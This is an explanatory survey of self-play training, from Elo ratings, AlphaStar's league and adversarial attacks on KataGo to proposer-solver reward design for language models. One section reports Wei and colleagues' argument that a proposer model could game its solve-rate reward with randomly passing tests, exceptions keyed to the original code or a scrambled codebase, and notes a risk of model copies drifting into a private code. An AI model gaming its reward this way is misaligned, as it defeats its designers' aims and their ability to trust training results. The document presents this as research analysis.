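A designer may care more about beating weak opponents than about low exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often can't lose on average, but it only breaks even against a player that always chooses rock, while paper would win every game. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent meant to exploit weak play, so the agent's training opponents include hand-made players that are too aggressive or too cautious.

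### What a rating leaves out

An Elo rating gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference:

A's expected score against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

An Elo lead of 35 points means an expected score of 55%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. If A is rated above B and B above C, the formula has to favour A over C, so it can't represent a cycle. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, and all play each other equally often. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest for each pair even though one side wins every game.

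The ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. If a second scissors player joins, rock wins two of its three matches and paper wins only one. Rock now ranks first and paper last, though the original players play the same way as before.

A member of the team that attacked Go programs gave an example in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The team's adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, a program it had never trained against. A human with that win rate against the world's top player, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245 and be among the best 250 players in the world. But the adversary lost to the team member, who called himself a weak amateur.

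In 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind showed how to separate the part of a game's payoffs that ratings can capture from the rest. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the payoff between two players can be defined as the share of games the first wins minus the share it loses. The table of these payoffs is always the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is the difference between the two players' ratings, where each player's rating is its average payoff against everyone. The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages zero for every player.

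Suppose A beats B in 85% of games, B beats C in 85%, and C beats A in 55%. The payoffs are 0.7 for A against B, 0.7 for B against C and −0.1 for A against C. If each player's game against itself counts as a draw, A averages (0.7 − 0.1)/3 = 0.2, B averages 0 and C averages −0.2.

| Match | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
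| A against C | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The ratings put A well above C and predict that A will win 70% of their games, but A wins only 45%. A is the best of the three on average, even though it loses to C more often than it wins.

Self-play suits a purely transitive game, but in a purely cyclic one, every gain against one opponent brings an equal loss against others, so looking for a single best player makes no sense. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed growing a varied population instead. Their method finds an equilibrium mix of the current players, then trains each player in that mix against the ones it already beats or draws with. In rock-paper-scissors, a rock player trains against scissors, while a scissors player trains against paper. The players become more specialised, but together they cover more of the game.

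### Tests for new versions

AlphaGo Zero used its best network so far to play all the self-play games. Each new version played 400 games against that network and replaced it only by winning more than 55%. A new version that was only as strong as the old one would pass about 2% of the time. Pollack and Blair had used a similar threshold in backgammon.

The test makes it less likely that a candidate passes by luck, but it doesn't prevent cycles. If the candidates are A, B and C, C would pass against A about half the time. B would then almost certainly pass against C, and A against B, which would return the program to its first player.

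AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network beat the current best before generating self-play games. It always uses the latest network instead. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero, so the requirement can't have been essential, although the match wasn't a controlled comparison of the two rules.

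Newer systems often use a test to decide which versions to keep as opponents, without discarding the old ones. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) adds an agent to the pool when its Elo rating is 10 points above the best so far. This is a low bar, since a 10-point lead means an expected score of only 51.4%, and ratings can still hide a cycle in which each agent beats the next. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* plays every member of a fixed-size league at regular intervals. It also trains against a separate store of its past versions, because it cycles through different styles as it learns.

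### Which past opponents to play

The simplest way to choose opponents from a pool is to sample every past version equally often, much as the hall of fame did in the 1990s. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this fictitious self-play. The agent loses games if it forgets how to beat earlier versions, but as the pool grows, it spends more of its time beating weak early ones.

Prioritised fictitious self-play, which DeepMind developed for AlphaStar, chooses opponents according to how the agent is doing against them. If p is the agent's win rate against a past version, it picks that version with a weight such as (1 − p)ᵏ. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, sets k to 1/2. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set it to 2. AlphaStar also used the weight p(1 − p) in some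 cases, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. For a pool of three past versions, the rules give:

| Win rate against the version | Equal sampling | k = 1/2 | k = 2 | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 16% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 48% | 76% | 21% |

With k = 2, the agent spends three-quarters of these games against an opponent that nearly always beats it. This is useful if the agent wins often enough to learn something. If it never wins, and gets no reward for coming close, it faces the same problem as a disengaged population. The weighting in the last column avoids this because it is low for hopeless matches as well as easy ones.

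Most systems mix the pool with games against the newest opponent. *FootsiesGym* uses the current policy for 80% of games.

Gavin and Bronz trained three simulated drones carrying nets to catch a fourth. Each side played half its games against the latest opponent and half against the weighted pool. To choose opponents, they needed a score separate from the reward. Pursuers got no reward when the evader crashed on its own, because Gavin and Bronz wanted them to chase it. But the score counted such a crash as a complete success for the pursuers, so they rarely faced evaders that crashed often. The score also counted a quick catch for more than a slow one.

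The researchers compared these drones with others trained only against the latest opponent, playing 10,000 games for each pairing:

| | Evader trained against the latest opponent | Evader trained against the weighted pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuers trained against the latest opponent | 50.9% caught | 22.5% caught |
| Pursuers trained against the weighted pool | 93.3% caught | 88.4% caught |

The left-hand column is the most informative because it shows that the pool-trained pursuers caught an evader from a separate training run far more often than the pursuers that had trained with it did. Someone who saw only the 50.9% might have thought the two sides were evenly matched because both were good.

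Training against past opponents doesn't always help, however. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), the best learning method tested on the card game won 43.5% of games against a fixed rule-based player after training against its current policy, and 40.6% after training against saved versions. Training against the current policy also gave better results against two weaker test players. A second learning method won 29.9% of games against the rule-based player after training only against that player, and 32.5% after ordinary self-play. The paper suggests that old opponents weaken the learning signal when training is short, and that their variety might help in a longer run. These tests also measure average results against three fixed players, whereas a pool of past opponents is mainly meant to prevent rare, severe losses.

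### AlphaStar's league

Past versions of one agent tend to share its blind spots. AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, added agents whose job was to find those blind spots. Its league had three kinds of agent, all of which were trying to win their games:

- Main agents played themselves and all the past agents in the league. They were the ones the designers wanted to be strong.
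- Main exploiters played the main agents and looked for the best response to them.
- League exploiters played all the past agents, and looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Each agent received the same reward for winning, but what it had to do to succeed depended on its opponents. A main exploiter could succeed with a crude early attack if the main agents weren't prepared for it, even if any prepared opponent would stop it. In ordinary self-play, a training rule would discard such an agent. In the league, the agent joined the pool of opponents, so the main agents had to learn to deal with its attack.

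Rock-paper-scissors shows how this could broaden a narrow player. If the main agent always chooses rock, an exploiter learns paper. The main agent switches to scissors, and the next exploiter learns rock. Once the pool holds all three in equal numbers, every move breaks even against it on average, and the next exploiter can easily beat a main agent that favours one move.

The drawback is the compute needed to train agents that nobody intends to use. *FootsiesGym* keeps AlphaStar's way of weighting opponents but draws them all from one agent's history instead of training independent exploiters. This takes much less compute, but the pool won't expose a weakness that no past version exploited.

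### How large a population

In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind tried to explain when a population of opponents is large enough. They argued that real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the number of strategies of about that skill that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because beginners have few ways to play that aren't simply bad, and near-perfect players have few ways to differ.

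Suppose a game has ten levels, each with its own rock, paper and scissors, and any strategy from a higher level beats any strategy from a lower one. If training keeps only one opponent, such as rock from level 1, then paper from level 1 beats it, and new strategies never have to come from a higher level. If training keeps all three strategies from level 1, only a strategy from level 2 or above can beat them all. To guarantee progress in this way, the population must be at least as large as the number of strategies in the largest level.

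That guarantee is usually unattainable for real games. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their argument implies that a program can train against fewer opponents if it starts above the widest part, for example by first imitating skilled humans, as AlphaStar did. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that returns diminish as populations grow, and that researchers with a limited budget have to stop training each member early, which fills the population with poorly trained policies.

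### A collapse at 50%

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a policy getting worse while its self-play score stays level. Two agents move around a grid of 100 tiles, painting each tile they stand on. An agent can also use a step to lock a tile so that its opponent can't repaint it. The agent that owns more tiles after 250 steps wins.

Singh first corrected five mistakes in the setup, including a lock bonus that the program added again on every step. After 8,000 training games in the corrected setup, the agent won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won 21.6%. While this win rate fell, the agent kept winning about half its games against its training partner.

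The agent lost 78% of its games against a random player. Singh suggests that the two agents had reached an equilibrium between narrowly specialised policies. At an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by switching policies. If only winning mattered, the agents can't have been at one, because the training partner could have raised its win rate from about 50% to 78% by moving at random. But the agents also received 0.1 for each tile they gained and 0.5 for each new lock, and only 1 for winning. They may have been close to an equilibrium of the game with those rewards, or they may have kept adapting to each other without settling into stable policies.

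Singh tried to remedy the collapse by replacing the training partner with the random player in 20% of games. Across ten training runs, the agents averaged 77.1% against a random player, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. These results are weaker evidence of general skill than they look, because the agents had also trained against the random player. The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run.

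Practice against the random player wasn't enough on its own either. In one run, Singh kept this practice but stopped rescaling the network's board inputs. By game 8,400, the agent was winning 97% to 100% of its recent games against its partner, but at the end of training it won only 12.6% against the random player. A terrible policy can therefore have a self-play score of 50% or close to 100%, depending on the run.

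### Adversaries against Go programs

Wang and colleagues asked whether a policy far stronger than any human could have gaps similar to those of an agent that loses to random play. They chose KataGo, which had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

Their adversaries learn much as KataGo did, except that they always play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from their own moves. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the fully trained KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early version, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

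The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained a second adversary, which found a different strategy. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win until shortly before the capture, often one move before.

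KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary while using 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. The Elo formula would rate the adversary, which loses to amateurs, about 620 points above KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

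Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles shrink as skill rises. Wang and colleagues took this to predict that contests involving a program as strong as KataGo would be mostly transitive, and they count their adversary's wins as evidence against it. Those wins may only mean that KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against humans suggests.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 search steps.

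Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to test whether KataGo's convolutional network was at fault. A convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points at each layer, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. The result in the fourth row of the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

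| Program | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
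| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more compute to train and often made them less reliable against deep search. But every defended program still lost regularly to some newly trained adversary. Most of the attacks were variations on the ring attack. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

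Over the nine rounds of training, each version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds when it had a moderate amount of search, partly because its training data still included games against them. This would look like steady progress on the grids that Cliff and Miller used in the 1990s. But learning to beat eight ring attacks didn't teach KataGo to beat the next one, though the differences between them look minor to a human.

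In the newest result, Ju and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Using 24 games from Wang and colleagues' original attack, they measured the probability of a successful attack as 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. They did not train a new adversary against their network, and several of KataGo's defences also worked against old attacks but failed against new ones.

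### Too little variety, or the wrong reward?

A defender of the win-or-lose reward can reply that the reward did not cause these failures. KataGo lost the games, and its reward counts a loss as bad, so a program that maximized that reward against every opponent would never lose to the ring attack. On this view, the programs only needed more training or more varied opponents.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, made a detailed case for the second of these in the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He thinks the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing totals from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and be counted again, so the group looks safer than it is. An adversary puts a large ring in real danger in almost every game, but Wu estimates that this happens in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games.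 Even if the program lost all of those, counting correctly would raise its win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, and it would take more of the network's capacity.

More training of the same kind therefore wouldn't necessarily help KataGo, which had already had a great deal. The transformer program also lost, so convolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because playing only an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

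Ju and colleagues' experiment complicates this, although they didn't design it to settle the question. They trained both of their networks for full-sized Go on a million games between strong humans, without any self-play, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Strong humans rarely get into these positions either. This fits Wu's explanation better, since the weakness appears wherever examples are scarce, whether the games come from humans or self-play.

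Singh's experiments suggest the same. An agent trained without the reward for winning, but with the random opponent and the rewards for tiles and locks, still won 87.1% of its games against a random player, compared with 93.9% for the matching run with the full reward. The run without the random opponent ended at 21.6%. Each condition was run only once, so the exact differences mean little, but the choice of opponent seems to have mattered far more than the reward for winning.

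So the reply is largely right about the reward, but it doesn't justify the success measure as a whole, because a reward for winning can only teach a policy to beat the opponents it meets in training. Varied opponents are also hard to supply. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and the last adversary still won 42% of its games against KataGo at the deepest search level tested.

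## Rewarding an agent that sets the problems, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, researchers have also tried to make training more varied by having one agent, the proposer, set problems for another, the solver. Both learn, so the designer needs a reward for setting good problems as well as one for solving them.

### Mazes with no way through

If a proposer's reward is simply the reverse of the solver's (1 if the solver fails and 0 if it succeeds), the proposer may be able to earn it by setting problems that can't be solved. Board games also give the two sides opposite rewards, but their rules are fixed and either side can win.

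*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with mazes. The proposer places the walls and the goal, and the solver has to reach the goal. Suppose the solver fails in a difficult maze 90% of the time. The proposer earns an average of 0.9 for that maze, but it would earn 1 for walling off the goal, however much the solver improved. The solver would get zero in the walled-off maze whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from. Placing the blocks at random doesn't work well either, because they rarely line up into walls, so the solver gets little practice with anything like a real maze.

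A designer can either filter out impossible problems, as Lu and colleagues did with their search questions, or change the reward so that the agent gets no reward for setting an impossible problem.

### Tasks the proposer has already done

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues had the proposer, Alice, carry out each task before the solver, Bob, tried it. Alice moves around a small simulated world, perhaps turning off a light or opening a door, and then stops. In one version, Bob has to put everything back as it was. In the other, the world resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped.

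If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are:

Bob's reward = −c · t_B

Alice's reward = c · max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant c only sets the scale of the reward. Alice earns something only if Bob takes longer than Alice, and Alice's own steps count against the reward. Each episode has a time limit, t_max. If Bob doesn't finish, t_B is set to t_max − t_A, so Alice earns c · max(0, t_max − 2t_A).

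With a limit of 30 steps and c = 1, Alice earns 24 for a 3-step task that Bob can't do, 10 for a 10-step task that Bob can't do, and nothing for one that takes 15 steps or more. Alice therefore earns the most by setting the shortest task that Bob can't do. That task is usually only slightly harder than ones he can already do, so he has a good chance of learning it, and Alice then has to find another.

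Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that, at equilibrium, Bob takes the fastest route from any state to any other. They assume a world with a finite number of states, no randomness, and tasks that Bob can always do as quickly as Alice. Alice must earn zero at equilibrium, because if Alice earned more on some task, Bob would be taking longer than necessary and could do better by switching to the fastest route. If Bob were still slow at a task that Alice never sets, Alice could start setting it, do it by the fastest route, and earn a positive reward, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium either.

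Training may not reach that point. Held and colleagues argued that the scheme was unstable, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that instability would require a sudden jump in Bob's policy, which they considered unlikely. In a corridor with 25 positions, they compared a learning Alice with one that moved at random. The random Alice's tasks helped Bob at first but later held him back, because they never included long trips. With the learning Alice, Bob eventually did as well as an agent given a carefully tuned bonus for visiting rarely seen positions.

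The method needs a world that is nearly reversible or can be reset. If Alice could smash a vase and Bob had to restore it, Alice would again earn a reward for an impossible task. The method also limits the proposer, Alice, to tasks it can do itself.

### The gap between two solvers

Dennis and colleagues wanted a proposer that could build whole environments, without having to solve them. They added a second solver to check whether a maze was solvable. The main solver is the protagonist, the second is the antagonist, and the proposer's reward is the difference between their results:

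regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

Regret normally means the difference between the best result anyone could have achieved and the result an agent did achieve. Nobody knows the best possible result in a newly built maze, so the antagonist's result stands in for it. The researchers called the method PAIRED. Each solver makes several attempts, and the proposer's reward is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average:

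| Maze | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's average | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Antagonist succeeds, protagonist succeeds in one attempt out of four | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Solvable, but too hard for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The antagonist receives the same reward as the proposer, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Once the protagonist has mastered simple mazes, the proposer can earn more only from mazes where the antagonist still does better than the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues found that solvers trained this way did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed environments than solvers trained on random environments or against a proposer rewarded for every failure.

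They also proved that, in the ideal version, a policy that minimises its worst regret succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every success is worth clearly more than every failure. Maximising the worst result does not guarantee this, because if one environment is impossible, every policy has the same worst result.

In practice, how well the reward works depends on how good the antagonist is. The maze in the last row of the table might teach the protagonist a great deal, but the proposer gets no reward for it. Another weakness is that training can't always reduce regret, as *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out. Suppose a maze ends in two identical doors, the goal is behind one of them, and the solver can open only one. A policy that happens to open the right door in that maze would always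 succeed, while a solver that can't tell which door is right succeeds half the time. Its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains, so the proposer could keep setting this maze even though the solver has nothing more to learn from it.

Later methods estimated regret without a second solver. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked several of these estimates and found that they tracked the solver's success rate instead of its regret. Solvers therefore spent much of their training on environments they had already mastered. The researchers got better results by choosing environments the solver could solve sometimes but not always.

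### Half right is best

The measure that Rutherford and colleagues used is called learnability. If s is the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, then:

learnability = s(1 − s)

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses game levels using the formula s(1 − s), where s is the solver's success rate, and credits it to a 2023 paper by Tzannetos and colleagues. The formula is zero for problems that the solver always or never solves, and highest for those it solves half the time. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, it is also the variance of the result. Two attempts at the same problem have different results with probability 2s(1 − s). Many learning algorithms for language models learn by comparing such attempts, so they learn nothing from a problem when every attempt has the same result.

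AlphaStar had already sometimes used the same formula to weight its choice of past opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock's earlier formula for reduced virulence also becomes 4x(1 − x) when v is 0.5, where x is the share of rivals a parasite beats.

Many designers of language-model systems have used a different rule, which gives the proposer 1 − s but nothing if s is zero. Both rules exclude impossible problems, but they disagree about the rest:

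| Successes in 8 attempts | s(1 − s) | 1 − s, or 0 if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is s(1 − s), where s is the solver's success rate, the agent that sets the problems gets more than twice as much for a problem solved in four of eight attempts as for one solved in only one. If the reward is 1 − s, it gets 75% more for the harder problem.

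A proposer that follows the second rule still has some reason to hold back, because it doesn't control the exact number of successes. Let p be the true probability that the solver succeeds. All eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer then gets nothing. Its average reward is:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

With eight attempts per problem, the average reward is highest when p is about 26%. A problem with a 2% chance of success earns an average of 0.13, compared with 0.65 at the peak, because usually all eight attempts fail. With 64 attempts, the peak moves down to about 6%. So a designer who uses more attempts to measure the solve rate more precisely also pushes the proposer towards harder problems. With a reward of s(1 − s), the peak stays at 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

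### Models that write their own problems

Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025) uses one language model as both proposer and solver. The solver has to predict the output of a short Python program, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The system checks the answers by running code. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), which uses Absolute Zero for comparison, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − s for any problem that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

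Huang and colleagues published R-Zero the same year. It trains a proposer, called the challenger, together with a solver on problems from several domains, and it too favours problems near the limit of the solver's current ability. Both rewards depend mainly on how the solver does, so two equally hard problems can get the same reward even if only one teaches something useful.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted Absolute Zero's reward for real software. One 32-billion-parameter model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it explores a code repository, works out how to run its tests, breaks the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. As solver, it sees the broken code and what was cut from the tests, and has to make all the tests pass. A failed attempt can become a new, more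 complex bug for it to repair.

Before the solver sees a bug, a program checks that the proposer's files are consistent, for example that the tests pass on the original code and that some fail on the broken version. The proposer's reward is then:

- −1 if the bug fails these checks
- −0.8 if every attempt to repair the bug succeeds, or every attempt fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

For bugs that pass the checks, this reward is the last column of the table above multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. It therefore ranks those bugs in the same order and peaks at the same solve rate, about 26% (Wei and colleagues put it at around 20%). The change lets the designer set how much lower the reward is for an invalid bug than for a valid one that is too easy or too hard to be useful. The proposer still gets some credit for passing the checks, so it can learn to do that first.

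The trained model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. The model stayed ahead of one trained on the same repositories with human-written problem descriptions and tests. But when Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the proposer's reward, leaving 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, performance hardly changed. They suspect that the proposer can learn too little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy number.

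The instructions for breaking the code mattered more. When simply asked to add a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and the best results came from also asking it, some of the time, to undo old changes from the project's history.

### Hitting the target without teaching anything

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that their method would eventually fail if the proposer became good enough at its task. In chess, a player that gets better at winning gives its opponent harder and more varied games. A proposer instead aims for a particular solve rate, and it may find a way to reach that rate regardless of the solver's skill, which would leave the solver no way to improve.

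The simplest way is a test that ignores the code and passes at random with the preferred probability. The designers could add rules to prevent this, but the proposer could get round each one:

1. If the designers require a test to give the same result every time, the proposer can calculate a random-looking number from the text of the solver's code. The same code always gets the same result, but different attempts pass or fail as if by chance.
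2. If the original code has to pass, the test can recognise that code and make an exception for it.
3. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program itself, then scramble the whole codebase so that no solver can find it.

No reward based only on the solve rate can prevent this. A test that passes half the time at random earns the highest possible learnability, because s(1 − s) measures how much the results vary, regardless of the cause. PAIRED would also overestimate the regret on such a test. With enough attempts, the antagonist will almost certainly pass at least once, while the protagonist averages one-half, so the estimated regret is about 0.5. The true regret is zero, since no policy could average more than one-half.

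A proposer with less freedom could still choose one narrow kind of problem and adjust its difficulty. Wei and colleagues call this the tunnel-vision challenger. It might set long multiplications and add digits as the solver improves, or join several ordinary tasks and require the solver to complete them all. Suppose the solver completes each task 80% of the time and the results are independent. Joining six tasks gives a solve rate of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If the solver improves to 90% per task, the proposer can bring the solve rate back to about 25% by joining 13 tasks. The reward stays close to its maximum, and the proposer never has to set a new kind of problem.

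This is an argument about what the reward encourages. Wei and colleagues didn't see their model use any of these strategies in their training runs, which lasted 150 steps. They also note that even a very capable proposer might not find the strategies if it had no information about how its training worked.

They suggest basing the problems on large and varied real material, such as many different code repositories, so that the proposer has less reason to invent artificial ones. They also recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and stopping its training before it finds the best strategy for its reward, since it can still learn to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty. They advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued contact with human language, because two copies of a model could drift into a private code that works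 well between them.

The second suggestion is unusual because it relies on the proposer not getting too good at earning its reward. It also conflicts with one of the main attractions of self-play, that more training should keep producing more progress.

### A guide for theorem writers

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier work on language models and found a narrow habit of this kind. Their model proved theorems in Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check. They collected 3,323 theorems and counted how many the model proved at least once during training.

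They used three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, as solver, proposer and guide. A round goes as follows:

1. For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem, old and new, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proves no more than half the time, and the proposer trains on its own reward.

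The proposer's reward for a new theorem is:

reward = (1 − s) × guide's score

The first factor is zero if every proof attempt fails, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide rates the theorem's relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and sets redundancy to 1 if the theorem includes assumptions it doesn't need. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero. Otherwise it is:

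relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A useful theorem with relevance 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves it in half its attempts, the proposer earns 3.5, before the system rescales the rewards within each round.

To test the guide, the researchers trained another proposer on the first factor alone. Over 80% of its theorems ended up with "or" in their conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the original 3,323. These conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the originals. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding parts can make a theorem confusing without making it more useful. The unguided proposer produced far more theorems of suitable difficulty than the guided one, but its solver proved fewer of the original theorems.

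The full method ran for more than 230 rounds and generated over 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By round 200, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model did with four attempts at each theorem. This comparison favours the small model, which had trained on those theorems throughout the run.

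Bailey and colleagues also estimated how many theorems each method would prove if training continued indefinitely, by fitting an S-shaped curve to its progress. This estimated ceiling was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the solver practises only on the original theorems. Nobody can check the ceiling directly, but the estimate varied by only about 1.1% when the researchers refitted the curve on random halves of the data.

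The guide accounts for a fairly small part of this improvement. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference not much larger than the variation between fits. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more. When the researchers removed both the guide and the unsolved theorems, the proposer still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

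They also tried leaving the proposer untrained, so that it couldn't learn to exploit its reward. This did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than training the proposer without a guide, even though the proposer trained that way wrote mostly convoluted "or" statements. The untrained proposer did worse because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

The guide's success owes a lot to the people who wrote its instructions. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the problems the proposer wrote, and told the guide to give lower scores to problems with the faults they found. The final rules give zero to a conclusion that joins several unrelated claims with "or", so it isn't surprising that such theorems remained rare. Problems with other faults might still score highly, and the guide doesn't learn.

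The solver's training can also cause the proposer to fail. With another learning algorithm, the solver's attempts at a problem soon became almost identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. Nearly every new theorem then earned the proposer zero reward, leaving it almost nothing to learn from. This resembles the disengagement Watson and Pollack studied. The estimated ceiling was about the same as without a proposer.

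### Valid, correct and well built

The guide in Bailey and colleagues' system is a language model, whose assessment of a problem could be wrong. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, used measurements instead. Their system, OPT-Zero, learns to turn practical decisions, such as how much of each product a factory should make, into equations and code. The "solver" in the title is the optimisation software that finds the best answer to those equations, not the agent that attempts the problems.

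The proposer writes a description of a problem, its equations, and code to solve them. Its reward is the product of three numbers:

reward = valid × correct × structure

The first is 1 if the optimisation software can find a best answer and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the proposer's code gives the same answer and a smaller fixed value otherwise. The third measures how much the parts of the problem depend on each other. It rises with the number of variables and constraints that have an effect and with how closely the constraints are linked through shared variables, but duplicated parts don't raise it.

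Multiplying the numbers prevents a proposer from making up for one failure with success elsewhere. An elaborate problem with no possible answer gets zero reward, whereas adding the numbers could still give it a substantial reward for its structure. A valid problem with faulty code can still earn a small reward, which is useful early in training, when most of the proposer's code may not work.

The solve rate affects the third factor, though it isn't a factor itself. After each round, the system adjusts the structure it rewards to match the problems that the solving agent gets right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. It also throws away new problems that the agent always or never solves.

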